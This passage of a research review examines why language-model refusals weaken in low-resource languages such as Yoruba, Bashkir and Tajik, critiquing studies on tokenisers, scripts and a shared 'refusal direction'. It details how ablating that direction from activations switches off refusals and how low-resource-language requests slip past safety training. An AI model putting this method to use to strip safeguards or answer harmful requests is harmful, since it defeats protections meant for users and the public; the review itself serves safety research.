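*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studies low-resource languages using Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on only one language. Separately trained models don't share axes, so cosine similarity between their activations is meaningless. The study instead uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same sentences relative to one another. For English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, CKA was 0.39 to 0.58 higher with correctly matched sentences than with shuffled ones, about the same difference as for high-resource pairs. Nothing about Swahili or Amharic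 as languages seems to stop a model from organising meaning much as it does for English. This doesn't show that a single model trained on English and one of these languages would represent both in the same place, and most multilingual models are trained on far more English.

### Too little text or too few translations

The Goldfish models also give some of the clearest evidence that the amount of training text matters. They come in versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes per language, and CKA rose with each increase.

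Multilingual models are often trained on very little text in low-resource languages. Kargaran and colleagues reproduce Meta's figures for Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. German, the next largest identified language, made up 0.17%, and Indonesian made up 0.03%. Swahili and Yoruba don't appear among the 27 languages above 0.005%. We don't have such figures for the newer models in the safety studies, so we can't plot a language's distance from the shared concept space against its amount of training text.

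Low-resource languages also have few translations, which could matter because translated text shows a model the same meaning in two languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) tests this with English–Finnish models trained on different amounts of translated text. All the models formed shared representations, and after about 200 billion tokens of training, the amount of translated text made no difference to overall alignment. A shortage of translations is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of weaker alignment for a language like Finnish. It might matter more for Yoruba, which has far less ordinary text to learn from. Other groups have improved alignment by adding translations to the training data.

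### Tokenisers

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from text dominated by Latin letters. Common English words get a token each, while words in rarer scripts end up in pieces. If a character isn't in the vocabulary at all, many tokenisers fall back on the raw bytes that computers use to store it, one for a basic Latin letter but three for a Chinese character. *Languages are Modalities* (2025) gives counts for one sentence with the tokeniser of Llama 3.2 1B:

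| Version | Tokens | Tokens per character |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 0.3 |
| Khmer in Latin letters | 35 | 0.5 |
| Khmer in Khmer script | 104 | 1.7 |

At 1.7 tokens per character, many tokens cover only part of a character and carry almost no meaning on their own. The model has to combine them into words before it can represent the concept.

Fragmentation depends on script as well as on resources. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English, according to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). Hindi has far more text than Odia but still needs over four times as many tokens as English, which is much more than many lower-resourced languages in Latin script need.

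Models tend to perform worse in languages that need more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares tokens per word with exam accuracy for ten models in five subjects. The relationship was negative in all 50 model-subject pairs but statistically significant in only 24. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect, because languages with little training text also get few vocabulary entries.

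In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of 1 billion parameters and varied only the tokeniser. Some models were trained on a single language, and others on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each tokeniser had 64,000 vocabulary entries, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. When the training languages had more entries, MEXA alignment scores were substantially higher in the first half of the network. The English–German model first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and at layer 10 with the two-language one. Alignment in the later layers was high with either tokeniser, so a poor tokeniser mostly delayed a language's alignment with the shared space but did not prevent it.

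Better tokenisers did little to help the models learn one language from another. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with one trained on the same amount of text in the other language but no English. Adding English text helped the models predict French, made little difference for German and made them worse at Arabic and Chinese. The languages ranked in the same order with all four tokenisers. Some sharing between languages did improve, however. The researchers found the neurons that stored a fact in one language and switched them off while testing the same fact in the other. For Arabic, this did 10% as much damage as switching off the language's own neurons when the tokeniser covered 419 languages, and 33% as much when it covered two.

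The models in this experiment were trained on billions of tokens in each language. A model trained on only a little Khmer text has far fewer chances to learn what the fragments mean, so tokenisation could do more harm in that model.

### Script or scarcity

In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer harmful requests in Japanese and Korean than in Polish. Script seems at first to explain the difference. The amount of training text probably doesn't, at least for Japanese, which made up 0.10% of Llama 2's training text, compared with 0.09% for Polish. Llama 3.1's mix may be different.

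Yet Llama refused harmful requests no more often in Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, than in Khmer, Sinhala or Burmese, which have their own scripts. Script therefore makes no consistent difference to refusal among low-resource languages, and scarcity of training data better explains why they do badly as a group.

Serbian isolates the effect of script better than comparisons between languages such as Japanese and Polish, which differ in much more than writing. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other exactly. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to list the features that each version activated. The overlap (features in common divided by features active in either version) averaged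 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrasing a sentence in the same script gave an overlap of about 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. In the largest model, the overlap between scripts reached 0.65.

A different alphabet therefore needn't prevent a model from reaching the same concepts, even when the two scripts share no tokens. But Serbian is a favourable case, because both scripts are in everyday use and a model can learn from plenty of text in each. Karne also chose sentences with similar token counts in the two scripts, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one script needs six times as many tokens as the other.

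Hindi and Arabic are also widely written in Latin script. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared each language's two scripts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that their activations became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers, where the model is preparing its output. Adding a direction to the activations could switch the script of a reply while largely preserving its meaning. This fits with the survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026), which describes earlier work by Saji and colleagues as showing that models encode concepts alike in native and Latin script.

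More efficient tokenisation doesn't always come with a higher alignment score. Kargaran and colleagues found that Standard Arabic had a lower MEXA score in Latin letters than in Arabic script in both Llama 1 and Llama 3.1, even though Llama 1's tokeniser splits Arabic script almost into single characters. This is probably because the models were trained on far more Standard Arabic in its usual script, and this familiarity mattered more than efficient tokenisation. But among very low-resource languages, those in Latin script tended to score higher. When a model has seen little of a language in any script, familiar letters may help. That would also explain why romanising text has helped models with some low-resource languages.

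Scarcity of training text seems to be the main reason why languages like Yoruba lie far from the shared space, and an unfamiliar script adds to the distance mostly by fragmenting the text. Neither factor explains Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text. Their differences from English in grammar and vocabulary might, as might differences in how much safety training Meta did in each language. The controlled experiment by von Rad and colleagues can't separate the effect of script from that of linguistic distance from English, because German and French are related to English and share its alphabet, while Arabic and Chinese are unrelated to it and use other scripts. A fairer comparison would need languages such as Finnish, which uses Latin letters but is unrelated to English, and Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet.

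## Does the English refusal direction work in low-resource languages?

If Yoruba lies far from the shared concept space, the English refusal direction might have no effect on how a model handles Yoruba requests. Researchers can test this by ablating or adding the direction. If removing it makes a model answer Yoruba requests it used to refuse, the model's refusals in both languages depend on that direction.

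In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Wang and colleagues ran this test in 14 languages and concluded that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so Ivanova repeated the test with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a later preprint.

### How Wang and colleagues chose a direction

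Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset for this test. They took harmful requests from three English collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, then used Google Translate to translate them into 13 other languages. The 14 languages come from seven families and use seven writing systems. Because the requests are the same in every language, differences in subject matter can't explain a gap in results between two languages.

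For each language from which they wanted a direction, Wang and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They gave the model harmful and harmless requests in that language and noted which first tokens were typical of its replies to the harmful ones. In English the main one was "I", as in "I cannot", and in German it was "Ich".
2. They gave each harmful request a refusal score and discarded requests with a negative score.
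3. They sampled 128 of the remaining harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, and computed the difference in means at every layer and at each template token after the request.
4. They ablated each of these candidates in turn while the model read 32 other harmful requests, and kept the candidate that lowered the refusal score most. They excluded any that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much overall.

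The refusal score is

refusal score = log(P) − log(1 − P)

where P is the total probability that the model's reply will start with one of the typical refusal tokens. The score is 0 when P is 0.5 and about 2.2 when P is 0.9. A negative score means that the model will probably start its reply in some other way.

The fourth step matters because most differences in means have little to do with refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen English direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on a general knowledge exam only fell from 68.5 to 68.0. Ablating two other candidates, picked at random, left refusal rates of 100% and 55%.

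### Ablation and addition in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues found that removing the English refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages they tested, using models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the direction raised the rate to 87%.

Wang and colleagues also took directions from German, Chinese and Thai to test whether English has a special role, for example because the model converts each request into something like English before deciding whether to refuse. Removing any one of these directions brought compliance close to 90% or higher in nearly every language, including English, and raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to over 90%. A direction computed only from Thai requests can therefore switch off refusals in English. Qwen2.5-7B's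 directions worked even though the model complied with 13.5% of harmful requests in German, 14.9% in Chinese and 21.0% in Thai, all above Wang and colleagues' 10% threshold.

In the reverse test, adding the English, German or Thai direction at a single layer reduced compliance to near zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance rate fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. The rate also stayed higher in Yoruba than in other languages with the German or Thai direction.

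In Wang and colleagues' ablation test, Gemma initially refused more than 40% of harmful Yoruba requests, and removing the English direction eliminated most of those refusals. This fits poorly with their explanation for what happened when they added the direction in Yoruba, which is that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where safety alignment doesn't exist. They may have added too little of the direction. When Aziz and colleagues varied the amount in Qwen2.5-7B, low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate. A test with one fixed amount could therefore understate how well the direction works in Yoruba.

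### Parallel directions

Wang and colleagues think the Thai refusal direction works in English because the directions from different languages are roughly parallel. At each layer, they compared each language's chosen direction with the differences in means of every other language. The cosine similarity was highest around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B, close to the layers where they had extracted the directions.

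Some geometry shows why this would make ablation transfer. Suppose that a second direction has cosine c with the one we remove. Ablation deletes the part of the second direction that lies along the first, which leaves

remaining length = √(1 − c²)

as a fraction of the original. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% is left. At 0.46, the cosine between the Swahili and English directions in Llama that Oppong and colleagues measured, 89% is left. Removing an English direction should therefore do little to a Swahili one if the cosine is that low, unless refusals in Swahili depend on the English direction anyway.

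Wang and colleagues present the similarities as heat maps and give no numerical value for Yoruba. They also plot the activations in two dimensions with an arrow for each language's refusal direction, but they describe the arrows as illustrative in a footnote. For Yoruba, their evidence that the directions are parallel is therefore less exact than their evidence that ablation works.

Two further results suggest that languages share only a narrow part of the refusal direction. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five refusal axes to their models and found that only the first transferred across languages. Wang and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction taken from Yoruba had little effect in most other languages. Removing it had more effect in Gemma, which refuses harmful Yoruba requests more often than the other two models do.

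### Adding the English direction in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova translated PolyRefuse into the three new languages with Google's paid translation service and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 61.5% in Yoruba. She calls Belarusian partially aligned and the other three strongly misaligned.

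Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows her results alongside Wang and colleagues' result for Yoruba. The last column shows the fall in compliance as a proportion of the starting rate.

| Language | Model | Before | After | Share of compliance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% |
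| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.28 | 52% |

Ivanova concludes that the English direction has a limited ability to impose refusal where the model represents a language poorly. That fairly describes the final refusal rates, but the direction still had a large effect. In Tajik, it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 8% to 57%. This rise of 49 percentage points is about twice the rise in Belarusian, where the rate could rise by only 24 points. In all three strongly misaligned cases, the English direction prevented about half of the replies that would otherwise have counted as compliance.

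Some of the new refusals may not be objections to harm. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) similarly pushed activations along the English direction, and one annotator checked 128 replies by hand. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most apparent refusals were statements of uncertainty about the language. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of apparent refusals in Yoruba were genuine. Ivanova's 14-billion-parameter model is much closer in size to the smaller ones, and she relied on WildGuard's automatic labels.

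### The normalised effect of ablation

Ablation has the opposite problem. In Tajik, the model already complied with 92% of harmful requests, so removing a refusal direction could raise the rate by at most 8 points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. For the English direction in Belarusian, compliance rose from 0.24 to 0.99:

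(0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 = 0.99

Bashkir's own direction shows how raw rates can mislead. After Ivanova ablated it, the model complied with 72% of harmful requests in Bashkir. On its own, that number looks like a successful attack on the model's refusals, but the rate had been 88% before:

(0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 = −1.30

Removing Bashkir's supposed refusal direction thus made the model refuse more often. A strong effect can also look small in percentage points. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7 points, from 92% to 99%, but this eliminated 89% of refusals.

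The next table covers every pair of languages in Ivanova's results. Each cell gives the compliance rate after ablation, followed by the normalised effect calculated with the formula. The column headings give the compliance rate before ablation.

| Direction taken from | Tested on English (4.9%) | Tested on Belarusian (24.7%) | Tested on Bashkir (87.9%) | Tested on Tajik (92.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
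| English | 99.8% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 | 97.7% / 0.81 | 99.1% / 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 93.2% / 0.93 | 95.5% / 0.94 | 89.5% / 0.13 | 96.5% / 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 5.9% / 0.01 | 43.9% / 0.26 | 72.2% / −1.30 | 84.6% / −0.91 |
| Tajik | 33.2% / 0.30 | 71.9% / 0.63 | 88.6% / 0.06 | 92.0% / 0.00 |

The English refusal direction works in every language tested, including Bashkir and Tajik. When this model does refuse a request in Tajik, it evidently relies on much the same direction as in English. The Belarusian direction works well in English and Belarusian, less well in Tajik, and hardly at all in Bashkir.

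Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, which is 63% of the possible increase, and from 5% to 33% in English. With 572 test requests per language, these changes are far too large to be due to chance. Ivanova's claim that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal reliably in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction seems to be a weak or noisy version of the English one.

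The normalised effect is imprecise when compliance starts very high. In Tajik, compliance could rise by only 8 percentage points, or about 46 requests, so a few changed labels can change the result a lot. Ivanova's 95% interval for compliance in Tajik after ablating the Tajik direction runs from 89.9% to 94.1%. Even if we treat the starting rate as exact, the normalised effect could be anywhere between −0.26 and 0.26.

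Negative values are also hard to interpret, because the formula divides a fall in compliance by the largest possible rise. The −1.30 for Bashkir overstates the change, in which refusals rose from about 69 requests to 159. That increase is still too large to be noise, and nobody has explained it. Ablating an unsuitable direction may have damaged the model's Bashkir, so that WildGuard labelled more of its confused replies as refusals.

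### Measuring refusal where there is almost none

The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed, possibly because the model represents refusal differently in those languages or because there were too few refusals to compute a direction from.

Wang and colleagues discard harmful requests with negative refusal scores so that the activations they average really do relate to refusal. In English this removes very little. But in a language where the model answers nearly everything, it should remove nearly everything. Aziz and colleagues, who extended PolyRefuse to more languages, give 260 harmful training requests per language. If models refuse these as often as they refuse the test requests, we can estimate how many would be left:

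| Language | Model | Refusal rate | Expected refusals out of 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 75.3% | 196 |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 43.4% | 113 |
| Yoruba | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 68 |
| Yoruba | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 44 |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 12.1% | 31 |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 21 |

Only Belarusian reaches the 128 requests that the method calls for. The estimate is rough because the filter uses the first token of the reply, while WildGuard classifies the whole reply. A helpful answer that starts with the Yoruba word for "I" could pass the filter. Wang and colleagues don't report how many Yoruba requests passed, or what they did if fewer than 128 were left.

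Ivanova writes that she replicated their pipeline, but she doesn't mention the filter, the refusal tokens for the new languages or the number of requests that remained. If she applied the filter, the Tajik direction may come from about 20 requests. If she didn't, it comes mostly from harmful requests that the model was about to answer, so it may contain little information about refusal. In both cases the direction would be poor, even if the model's few Tajik refusals worked exactly like its English ones.

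The shortage also affects the other steps. Finding the typical refusal tokens requires a reasonable number of refusals. So does choosing among the candidate directions, because the method selects the one whose removal lowers the refusal score most. We would expect the model to refuse two or three of 32 unfiltered requests in Tajik.

To separate the two explanations, one could compute the English direction from only 21 refused requests, or from a set in which the model answers 92% of the harmful ones, and check whether it still works. If it failed, we would have no reason to think that Tajik refusals are represented differently. Ivanova doesn't report such a test.

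The filter may also make directions look more parallel, because it keeps the Yoruba requests that trigger refusal, and these are the most likely to resemble refused English requests by the end of the template. Wang and colleagues therefore measured something closer to how refusal looks in Yoruba when it happens than to how a typical harmful Yoruba request looks. None of this affects the tests of the English direction, since the models refuse almost every harmful request in English and the test requests in other languages weren't filtered.

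### Layers

Ivanova's explanation is that the signal sits at a different depth. She took the English and Belarusian directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is nearly at right angles to the English one (cosine of about −0.01). Similarity to English is higher at other layers, peaking at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. If the Bashkir direction in the ablation tests also came from layer 30, that may have been the wrong layer. Ivanova doesn't report an ablation with a Bashkir direction from the later layers, so we don't know whether the signal there controls refusal.

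Measurements at a single layer could miss such a shift. Oppong and colleagues compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models, with their main results from layer 16. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the difference between harmful and safe requests retained less than 10% of the English direction. They take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least for these languages. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because they didn't add or remove any direction. They also estimate that their models had only about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal in these languages, so there was very little refusal to measure. In Ivanova's results, the English direction works in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction is perpendicular to it at layer 30, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out transfer.

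### Is the refusal direction universal?

The English refusal direction works in most tests. Removing it eliminated at least 80% of the remaining refusals in all three of Ivanova's languages and about 70% in Yoruba on Gemma. Adding it produced many new refusals, but refusal rates in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik stayed far below the English level. The main apparent exception is Arabic, where Faruna reports that the English direction reduced refusal in every model tested. However, Wang and colleagues found the opposite, and Faruna's figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent because they combine a starting refusal rate of 90% with a gain of 21 points.

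The stronger claim that any language will yield the same direction is supported only for languages in which the model refuses fairly often. Wang and colleagues restrict the claim to safety-aligned languages, and Ivanova's results suggest that it also holds for partially aligned ones such as Belarusian. If the model almost never refuses in a language, the current method can't show whether the direction is missing or just wasn't measured.

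Belarusian is also a weak test of whether the direction works in low-resource languages, because the model may benefit from its closeness to Russian. The evidence therefore depends mainly on Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova checked both translations through related languages she knows and was least confident in the Bashkir, so poor translations could explain some of the Bashkir results. Her study is also a single-author preprint that tested only Qwen2.5-14B, and the layer shifts in particular may be specific to that model.

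## Is the difference between harmful and harmless requests weaker in low-resource languages?

Models refuse many more harmful requests in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik when researchers add the English refusal direction to the activations. Without this addition, the activations of many such requests evidently don't lie far enough along that direction to trigger a refusal. One explanation is that harmful and harmless requests have clearly different activations in English but overlapping ones in low-resource languages. A harmful request in Yoruba would then have nearly the same activation as a harmless one, and the model would answer both.

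*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to insufficient separation between harmful and harmless prompts. It reports that harmful prompts in these languages lie closer to the harmless region than English ones do, and that the size of this shortfall in separation correlates strongly with the compliance rate. Aziz and colleagues call the overlap explanation "incomplete" because they find that a direction from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones.

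### How chat training separates harmful from harmless text

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) made an early version of the argument in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, which compared open models before and after chat training. They ran 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, through the models in each of four languages (English, German, Chinese and Hindi) and recorded activations at the final layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the activations vary most, and calculated what share of the variation along these directions lies between the toxic and non-toxic groups. This share is 0% if the two groups have the same average and 100% if each group has shrunk to a single point.

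In Llama 2 7B, chat training raised the English share from 0.81% to 61.20%, a gain of about 60 percentage points. The gain was only 27 points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

The two directions captured only about half of the total variation, so Verma and Bharadwaj repeated the comparison with ten directions and a second measure, the Bhattacharyya distance. It is 0 when two groups overlap completely and grows as the overlap shrinks. For two bell-shaped groups on a line with the same spread, it is

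distance = (difference between the averages)² / (8 × standard deviation²)

This gives 0.125 when the averages are one standard deviation apart and about 1.1 when they are three apart. Chat training increased the distance in English and, by a smaller amount, in German and Chinese. In Hindi it increased the distance in some models and reduced it in others. Verma and Bharadwaj also compared English and Hindi in a harder test, where the non-toxic sentences were toxic ones with a word or two changed. The English groups stayed apart, but the Hindi groups showed no clear difference in Llama 2 before or after training.

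Chat training thus has its largest effect in English, but this is only indirect evidence about low-resource languages. Verma and Bharadwaj describe their three non-English languages as medium-resource. Llama 2, the model behind the percentages above, is an extreme case because nearly 90% of its training text was English. The study also used toxic sentences, which aren't the same as harmful requests.

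The final layer is a questionable place to measure how well a model recognises harm, because activations there already reflect the reply it is about to give. Suppose Llama 2 apologises in response to a toxic English sentence but replies to a toxic Hindi sentence as it would to a harmless one. Its final activations for toxic and harmless sentences would then be easier to separate in English, even if the model recognised toxicity equally well in both languages.

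### The Yoruba anomaly

According to Wang and colleagues, refusal depends on parallel directions in different languages, yet models comply with far more harmful requests in some languages than in others. They attribute this difference to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the harmful requests that a model had answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it had refused.

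To test whether this position matters, they subtracted the average activation of refused harmful requests from that of answered ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations of refused requests made the models answer 20 to 70% of them, and subtracting it from the activations of answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them. A request's position between the two groups therefore affects the reply. But the test doesn't show why so many Yoruba requests start on the wrong side. The vector also compares answering with refusing, so it may have little to do with whether the model recognises harm.

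The main numerical evidence for poor separation comes from silhouette scores, which measure how compact and well separated the harmful and harmless groups are. Each cell in the table below gives the silhouette score, followed by the compliance rate for harmful requests.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 / 1.9% | 0.389 / 9.6% | 0.306 / 0.4% |
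| German | 0.218 / 3.5% | 0.241 / 13.5% | 0.288 / 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 / 11.9% | 0.196 / 14.9% | 0.283 / 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 / 10.0% | 0.214 / 21.0% | 0.276 / 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 / 82.9% | 0.288 / 74.0% | 0.230 / 56.6% |

English has the highest score in all three models. In Gemma, compliance rises each time the score falls, as the theory predicts. Llama and Qwen don't fit the theory, because in both models Yoruba has the second-highest score but by far the highest compliance rate.

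Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba score by saying that harmful requests are compact but poorly separated from harmless ones. This is possible because the silhouette score depends on the ratio between a request's distance from its own kind and its distance from the other kind. For example, if these distances were 78 and 100 units for a typical German request, the score would be 0.22. If they were 34 and 50 in Yoruba, the score would be 0.32, although the two kinds of request would be only half as far apart. The published table gives only the combined scores, so we can't tell whether the real distances follow this pattern.

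Even if the explanation is right, it weakens the argument. Wang and colleagues treat low scores in German, Thai and Chinese as evidence of poor separation, but they also say that separation is poor in Yoruba, where the score is higher. If the score can be either low or high when separation is poor, it can't be used to identify which languages have the problem. The explanation also doesn't account for German, where Llama has its lowest score but refuses almost all harmful requests. A more useful measure would be the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along the refusal direction, since that is the distance a request has to cover to trigger a refusal.

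The high Yoruba scores might also come from differences unrelated to harm. The harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, so they probably differ in style and subject too. A model that understands little Yoruba could still separate the two groups by these differences.

Ivanova found no such anomaly when she computed silhouette scores for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Silhouette score | 95% interval | Compliance rate |
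|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.345 to 0.377 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.155 to 0.195 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | not given | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.061 to 0.082 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.045 to 0.061 | 87.9% |

These scores support the view that harmful and harmless requests are less separated in low-resource languages. Compliance rises as the score falls, except that Tajik and Bashkir are reversed, and their intervals touch.

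The Yoruba result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Qwen2.5-7B had a silhouette score of 0.288 in Yoruba, more than three times that of the larger Qwen model, while their English scores are nearly the same. Yet the larger model refuses harmful Yoruba requests more often. If the silhouette score measured what matters for refusal, the larger model should score higher in Yoruba.

The weak separation may be partly due to the choice of layer. Ivanova measured every language at layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions are most similar to the English one at other layers. Harmful and harmless requests in these two languages may also be farther apart at those layers. Her scores therefore show weak separation at layer 30, but they don't establish that it is weak throughout the model.

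### Probes trained on matched prompts

Ifebi and colleagues avoided mismatched collections by using 385 matched pairs of requests. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrases in each harmful request with harmless ones, and human reviewers checked the results. They then used Google Translate to translate the pairs into the other 17 languages, which may have made some pairs less closely matched.

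A separate probe, trained for each language and layer, classified requests as harmful or harmless using the activation at the last template token. The probes were tested with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been the test set once.

In the first three resource tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward (0.5 is chance). The third tier includes Swahili, so the activations of Qwen and Aya contained enough information to recognise most harmful Swahili requests, yet both models complied with nearly all of them. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

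Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model fails differently at different resource levels. In the third tier, they think the model represents the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal, which they call subthreshold activation. In the lowest tier, they think the representation of harm itself collapses. Their study thus supports the weak-representation view mainly for the languages with the least text.

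Both findings about the probes are less certain than they look. The two requests in a pair differ only in the harmful phrases, so a probe could do well by learning which words tend to appear in harmful requests, without detecting harm in general. We would expect such a probe to have a high AUC in the early layers.

Conversely, the low AUC in Yoruba and Zulu could understate the harm signal. Each probe learned from only about 616 requests, each represented by thousands of numbers, so it could easily have missed a weak signal. The drop also occurs late in the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal direction that Wang and colleagues used comes from around layer 12. If the harm signal in Yoruba fades only in the last layers, it may fade after the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

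The silhouette scores in this study also fall from the third tier onward. Ifebi and colleagues computed them after projecting the activations onto the directions the probes found, so we can't compare the values with those of Wang and colleagues or Ivanova. The order of the tiers is clear by the middle of each model, and the separation doesn't recover in later layers. Guaraní has the lowest scores, near or below zero in every layer of all three models. A negative score means the requests are on average closer to the opposite group than to their own. Swahili scores well below the rest of its tier, which fits its high compliance rates.

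### Strong harm signals with weak refusal signals

If refusal fails because the harm signal is weak, then languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. Ifebi and colleagues measured the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the template. Across languages, the correlation between the two was +0.53 in Qwen, which fits the theory. But it was −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya, where languages with stronger harm signals tended to have weaker refusal signals. In some cases, Swahili, Scottish Gaelic, Yoruba and Zulu had an unusually large harm component for the size of their refusal component.

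Nobody has explained the negative correlations. At least in Llama and Aya, they are evidence against the idea that refusal is weak simply because the harm signal is weak. They could also arise because activations vary more overall in some languages than in others. For example, activations at the end of a request may be more spread out in languages that the model's tokeniser splits into many pieces.

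Ifebi and colleagues also classified the failure in each language at each layer. They called it upstream if the harm signal was too weak, downstream if the model represented the harm but suppressed refusal, and mixed if both the harm and refusal signals were weak. Most failures were mixed, a few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream.

This classification depends on their assumption that a model refuses when an activation's projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 0.95. A fixed threshold is doubtful because activations differ greatly in size between models. At layer 16, the English refusal direction that Oppong and colleagues computed is about four and a half times as long in Qwen2.5 as in Llama. Unless Ifebi and colleagues rescaled the activations first, which they don't mention, 0.95 would be much easier to exceed in Qwen than in Llama. Finding no downstream failures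 is therefore weak evidence that none occur.

### The angle between English and other languages

A large difference between harmful and harmless requests may still fail to trigger refusal if it points in a different direction from the one the model uses in English. Ifebi and colleagues compared the directions by measuring the first principal angle between each language's harmfulness subspace and the English one. They built each subspace from the weights of their probes. Each subspace has at most two dimensions because they trained probes for only two categories of harm, "all" and "unknown".

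The angle was between 40 and 65° for high-resource languages, depending on the model, and grew with each tier until it reached 85 to 90° in the lowest. It stayed much the same from layer to layer. The cosine of the angle gives the share of a vector's length that lies along the other direction:

| Angle | Share along the other direction |
|---|---|
| 40° | 77% |
| 65° | 42% |
| 85° | 9% |
| 90° | 0% |

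On this measure, the representation of harmfulness in Yoruba or Guaraní has almost nothing in common with the one in English. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact in these languages but receives too little input.

But noise could produce similar angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. If a Yoruba probe does little better than chance, its weights are mostly noise, and they will be nearly perpendicular to the English ones however the model represents harm. The large angles and the poor probe results in the lowest tier are therefore not fully independent evidence.

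Ifebi and colleagues don't report a baseline such as the angle between two English probes trained on separate halves of the English requests. If that angle were 40°, some of the apparent difference between English and German would come from the method.

### One refusal axis that transfers

Earlier work on English found that several directions can control refusal, so Ifebi and colleagues tested how many of them carry over to other languages. They started from the English refusal direction and fitted five orthogonal axes. For each axis, they computed a margin, the average projection of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. The fitting procedure favoured axes with large margins both in English and, on average, in the other languages.

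The first axis had a positive margin in other languages, though a smaller one than in English:

| Model | Margin in English | Average margin in other languages | Share of the English margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 | 55% |
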